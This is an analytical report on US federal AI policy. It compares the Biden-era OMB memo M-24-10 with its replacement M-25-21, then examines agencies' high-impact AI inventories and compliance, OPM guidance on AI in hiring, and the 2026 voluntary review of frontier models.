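Shalanda Young, Biden's OMB director, issued M-24-10 in March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). The table compares that memo with its replacement. The word counts are from Friedler and Selbst.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
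| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No such duty |
| Opting out | Offer a human alternative where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Watch for possible violations of civil rights law |
| Presumed list | Includes elections and many uses in education | Omits elections and most uses in education |
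| Who can rebut a presumption | Only the Chief AI Officer | An "appropriate agency official" |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt under conditions |
| Length | About 14,700 words | About 9,700 words |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI still mentions access to education, so a system that decides who gets a place in a program can qualify, although the agency no longer starts from a presumption that it does. Merging the categories also extended some safeguards. M-24-10 required appeals and public consultation only for AI that affected rights, but M-25-21's versions apply to all high-impact AI.

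The threshold for coverage also changed. The presumption in Young's memorandum covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome in a listed category, while the list in Vought's memorandum covers AI that is a principal basis for a decision. An agency could therefore decide that a system with significant influence on a decision falls outside the list.

The purchasing rules changed less. Young's M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), had already listed a ban on training with agency data as a best practice, and Vought made the ban firmer. He dropped her detailed terms for facial recognition and other biometric systems, including the requirement to submit facial recognition products to NIST for testing where practicable. OMB is supposed to cover biometrics in a separate "playbook". He also dropped her instruction that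 vendors identify possible biases in their systems and explain how they would reduce them.

### Does continuity outweigh change?

Friedler and Selbst argue that the continuity between the memoranda is more striking than the differences. The new memo keeps the definition of AI, the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories and the duty to stop non-compliant uses. Friedler and Selbst attribute this partly to the difficulty of applying broad principles directly to thousands of uses of AI across a large government. It needs what they call an "intermediate instrument", a document specific enough to follow and general enough for every agency. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo while working at the White House, so she has some stake in its legacy, but she and Selbst are candid about what the new memo cut.

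Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reached a similar conclusion in May 2025. The article wrongly dates the memos to April 15. It also treats the limit on training with government data and the publication of waivers as new, though Young had already included both in some form. Correcting this helps the article's argument, since both provisions are further examples of continuity.

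The argument holds up well for how agencies govern AI. Trump had revoked the order that told OMB to set minimum safeguards, and OMB could have chosen a different design. Canada, for example, has agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and the requirements increase with the score. Vought instead kept Young's approach and repeated her grounds for waivers almost word for word.

Vought's memo gives the people whom AI affects weaker protection than Young's did, most clearly against discrimination. Suppose VA uses a score to predict which patients will need hospital care, and among patients with a predicted risk of 10 percent, 10 percent of one racial group and 15 percent of another later need it. The score would understate the second group's needs, and fewer of its members might get help. Under Young's memo, VA would have had to look for this disparity and reduce it if it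 was harmful, whether or not it was illegal. Vought's memo requires agencies to monitor for possible legal violations and make "appropriate mitigations", which leaves much more to their judgment.

The concern is relevant to VA's real score. *Ameliorating Racial Unfairness in a VA Algorithm for High-Risk Veterans* describes a University of Pennsylvania project with VA to make the score fairer. It cites evidence of unintended bias in similar algorithms but notes that nobody has shown it at VA. The department can still do this work voluntarily.

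Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of the cuts may have been meant only to shorten the text, but they think the cuts to the language on discrimination were deliberate, because the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared entirely. They point out that Trump has rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Algorithms often cause this kind of harm without anyone intending it, so a duty limited to illegal discrimination may now cover little of the problem.

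Removing notice also weakens a safeguard that OMB kept, because a veteran who does not know that a score influenced a decision is unlikely to challenge the score. But people lost less in practice than a comparison of the two memoranda suggests. Young's safeguards took effect on December 1, 2024, only four months before Vought replaced them, and VA had extensions for almost all of its covered systems.

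The new memo also gives agencies more ways to avoid the safeguards, through pilots and through determinations by lower-level officials. Young's memo let only the Chief AI Officer rebut a presumption, based on a documented risk assessment. Vought's memo lets an official closer to the project make that decision, and that official may have more reason to want the system in use. The effect depends on how agencies read their instructions. One VA AI leader told the inspector general that the department had interpreted OMB's guidance as a directive to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", U.S. Medicine reports.

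## What do supporters and critics argue, and what does the agencies' record show?

Supporters of Executive Order 14179 argue that Biden's rules were slowing AI down. Critics reply that nobody has shown this, and that dropping the rules left people with less protection and the government with less information about the most capable models. Agencies' records give little support to the claim that Biden's rules held back federal use of AI. They support some of the critics' worries about safeguards, but contain too little detail to show whether anyone has been harmed.

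### Did Biden's rules hold AI back?

Trump made the supporters' case himself in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, 2026. He wrote that his administration had unleashed growth and investment by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers and researchers. He did not name any of these constraints or any project they had delayed.

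Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, responds in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that Biden's order contained only two main categories of rules for AI and cloud companies. The order's text supports his claim.

An essay from AEI, a free-market research institute, argues more broadly against government vetting of models. It says industry standards should develop from practitioners' experience, because a licensing regime can come to protect established companies from new ones. That worry is reasonable, but Biden's order did not introduce licensing.

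Supporters also argue that the United States must avoid delay while it competes with China. Trump gave this reason in May 2026 for postponing an earlier version of the June order. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he said the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China". The strength of this argument depends on how much delay a given rule causes, and Biden's reporting duty did not hold up any release. The voluntary process that Trump approved two weeks later gives officials up to 30 days with a model before its developer shares it with other partners, so a developer who takes part could wait longer than Biden's order required.

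Agencies' own accounts also suggest that Biden's safeguards were not the main barrier to using AI. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed about 20 of the compliance plans due in September 2025. The agencies mostly named the same barriers as in 2024: poor data, inadequate IT systems, and shortages of skills and money. The Energy Department repeated its complaint that staff could not use the latest tools while those tools awaited security authorization. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws on interviews with technologists from eight agencies, adds slow procurement, rigid budgets and a risk-averse culture.

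Some of these barriers are government rules, so supporters are partly right about bureaucracy. But most of these rules concern security, budgets and purchasing, and they predate Biden's AI order.

### What the growth in AI use shows

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and includes uses that agencies are planning or have retired. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies have deployed or are piloting.

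News reports give two different growth rates because they use different 2024 totals. Global Government Forum compares the 2025 figure with 1,757 uses, an increase of 105 percent. Brookings reports an increase of 69 percent, usually rounded to 70, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The higher total probably comes from a later, more complete version of the 2024 list.

Much of the increase reflects better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started listing research projects that it had previously left out. Without NASA, growth from the higher base falls from about 70 percent to about 51 percent. OMB also clarified its reporting instructions in 2024 and 2025, and nine agencies reported uses for the first time.

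Agencies' actual use of AI also grew. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of large agencies had reported giving at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot in 2025. But chatbots had improved, and AI companies were offering them to agencies for $1 or less under deals with the General Services Administration. No comparable group of agencies stayed under Biden's rules, so there is no direct way to separate the effect of Trump's order from these other causes.

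The trend also began earlier. Brookings reports that the 2025 total was five times the 2023 total, so reported uses roughly tripled in 2024, while Biden's order was in force. His safeguards did not become binding until that December, and reporting changes also inflated the 2024 figure. Even so, the increase makes it unlikely that his policy had seriously discouraged agencies from trying AI.

### Fewer uses carry the high-impact label

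Agencies classed 445 AI uses as high-impact in 2025, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. In 2024 they had classed 351 as affecting rights or safety, the equivalent categories under Biden. Such uses nevertheless fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent of the inventory.

Brookings tried to find out whether agencies had relabeled their riskier uses. It could match 207 of the 351 across the two years, and 175 of those had kept a high-impact label. Agencies had downgraded the other 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the 32 help FBI field offices triage threats. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision, although M-25-21 requires only that it be *a* principal basis. It is unclear what happened to the 144 uses that Brookings could not match.

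Another 110 uses fall into categories that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided they did not meet the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden memo, said the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would rather ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to establish.

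Friedler's test would be clearer but would also cover many minor uses, such as a tool that sorts documents before a caseworker reads them. Young used the phrase before Vought did, in her definition of rights-impacting AI, though her list of presumed uses was broader, as Clara Langevin notes in *Who Governs Government AI* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the two memos.

Outsiders can rarely check whether an agency has applied the high-impact label correctly. In *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier write that most inventory entries describe a use in a single sentence. They report that Veterans Affairs is developing a system to listen to calls to its crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide, and that this system is not classed as high-impact. They accept that an agency could run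 such a system responsibly, and they defend other uses, such as machine translation for border officers who have no interpreter, but they object that the public cannot tell the good uses from the bad.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put the seven safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their answers and updated inventories varied widely.

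| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and independent review as not done |
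| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the label from a records system; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Published no update and did not reply |

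Three other agencies, including the National Science Foundation, had identified no high-impact uses. The General Services Administration published an inventory without risk levels.

The Environmental Protection Agency's entry is the clearest sign of a breach, since M-25-21 required it to stop a non-compliant use unless an exemption applied. The five departments that did not report compliance may still have met the requirements, but they include some of the departments with the most sensitive systems. Homeland Security agents, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search for matches in a biometric database.

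Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse the department, because officials had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, added that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

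Compliance was also weak under earlier policies. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required under the main federal AI policies of the time. She expects M-25-21 to make the problem worse because it leaves more of the procedure to agencies that differ greatly in staff and expertise. The April results fit that concern, although some of the agencies that fell behind are among the largest.

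Agencies have hardly used waivers. None of the 2025 compliance plans that FedScoop examined disclosed a waiver. In April, its reporters found only one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived the tool's independent review, though it had not classified the tool as high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

Removing the high-impact label lifts all seven requirements at once and, unlike a waiver, does not need yearly renewal. A low number of waivers therefore does not mean that agencies apply the safeguards everywhere.

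### A test case: AI in federal hiring

M-25-21 lists hiring among the uses of AI presumed to be high-impact, but on August 27, 2026, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advised agencies that many uses of AI in hiring fall outside the definition of high-impact. His memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), cites Executive Order 14179 and a target of filling jobs within 80 days. The average is 87 days, according to OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr.

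*Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* (Starr) gives the supporters' best evidence that AI rules have slowed agencies. Starr writes that agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He argues that an employee who tries something new risks being accused of misuse, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. But the standard that made these agencies cautious was in the Trump administration's own memorandum.

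Kupor argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official's own review justifies that decision. For example, AI might summarize an applicant's résumé and compare it with the job's requirements, and an official might then read the underlying documents, evaluate them and reach an independent conclusion. Kupor applies the same reasoning to AI that recommends rejecting applicants, and even to AI that scores and ranks them, if an official can trace each score to the applicant's answers and the agency's scoring plan.

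Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and Kupor repeats this. He avoids a contradiction by distinguishing a real review from a nominal one. If officials merely approve the AI's output, or restate its reasons without checking them, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries told FedScoop that clear instructions were generally a positive step, but he objected that "a tool can have a really significant impact on an outcome" and still fall outside the safeguards. An official who starts from an AI summary may notice what it emphasizes and miss what it leaves out, even while making an honest effort to review the file.

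Kupor's distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply to a large pool of applicants. If 400 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each file, reading them all takes about 67 hours. Reading only the 40 that the AI ranks highest takes less than seven hours, but then nobody independently reviews the other 360. The AI's ranking is a principal basis for rejecting them, which makes the use high-impact by Kupor's test. AI could still speed up a full review by pointing to the relevant lines of each résumé, but it saves the most time when officials skip the lower-ranked files, and that kind of use should trigger the safeguards.

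Kupor's memo also contains a version of the argument that existing law is enough. He reminds agencies that rules on veterans' preference, disability accommodation, privacy and the validity of hiring tests apply whether or not a use is high-impact. He asks them to sample the results of AI that screens résumés to check its accuracy, and to keep records that auditors can examine. OPM plans to cover AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring.

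These laws protect applicants, but much of that protection depends on someone noticing a problem. Langevin describes the change between the two OMB memos as one from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterward. Applicants may never learn that AI ranked them, because M-25-21 dropped Young's notice requirement. Sanders and Schneier point out that French law, by contrast, requires the government to notify people when it automates a decision about them.

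### What the government knows about frontier models

Critics also argue that Trump left the government unable to see what the most advanced AI companies were doing. The companies' reporting duty ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, but the government kept some access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and other national security risks.

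In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software flaws. The announcement alarmed some federal officials and led the White House to back some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but called off the signing. Jones Walker reports that David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, had relayed Silicon Valley's objections by phone. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2.

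| | Biden's reporting duty | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Initially, those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those with advanced cyber capabilities, as judged by the National Security Agency's director using a classified benchmark |
| What the government receives | Reports from the developer | Access to the model |
| Timing | During development | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
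| Main risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |

Officials with access to a model can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's account. They could therefore learn more about a model with dangerous hacking capabilities through the June process than they did from Biden's reports. However, the process gives them less warning of models still in training, does not set up a review of biological risks, and allows developers to decline to take part.

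Some observers consider the June order a reversal. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls it a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach, but it also describes Biden's approach as voluntary, overlooking the reporting duty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the order fits the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation with companies.

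The text supports Wilson Sonsini's reading. Executive Order 14179 had named national security as one of the purposes of AI dominance, and the 2025 action plan had already recommended testing frontier models with their developers. In June, Trump also ruled out using the review provisions to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) reports that some critics called the order toothless for this reason.

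The administration's next actions look much more like a reversal. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in July.

Conner calls this a de facto licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* attributes that argument to Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan as a White House staffer, so Trump's opponents are not the only critics.

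The word "licensing" overstates the legal position. According to an article in Just Security, a mandatory scheme would need authority from a statute, and Trump did not invoke one in the June order. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it had already seen the government restrict a competitor's models, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction. Supporters of Executive Order 14179 criticized Biden's order as a burden, but that order had never led the government to decide when a company could release a model.

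Officials completed the review framework by its August deadline, but the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13. The unknowns listed that day in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) included which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.
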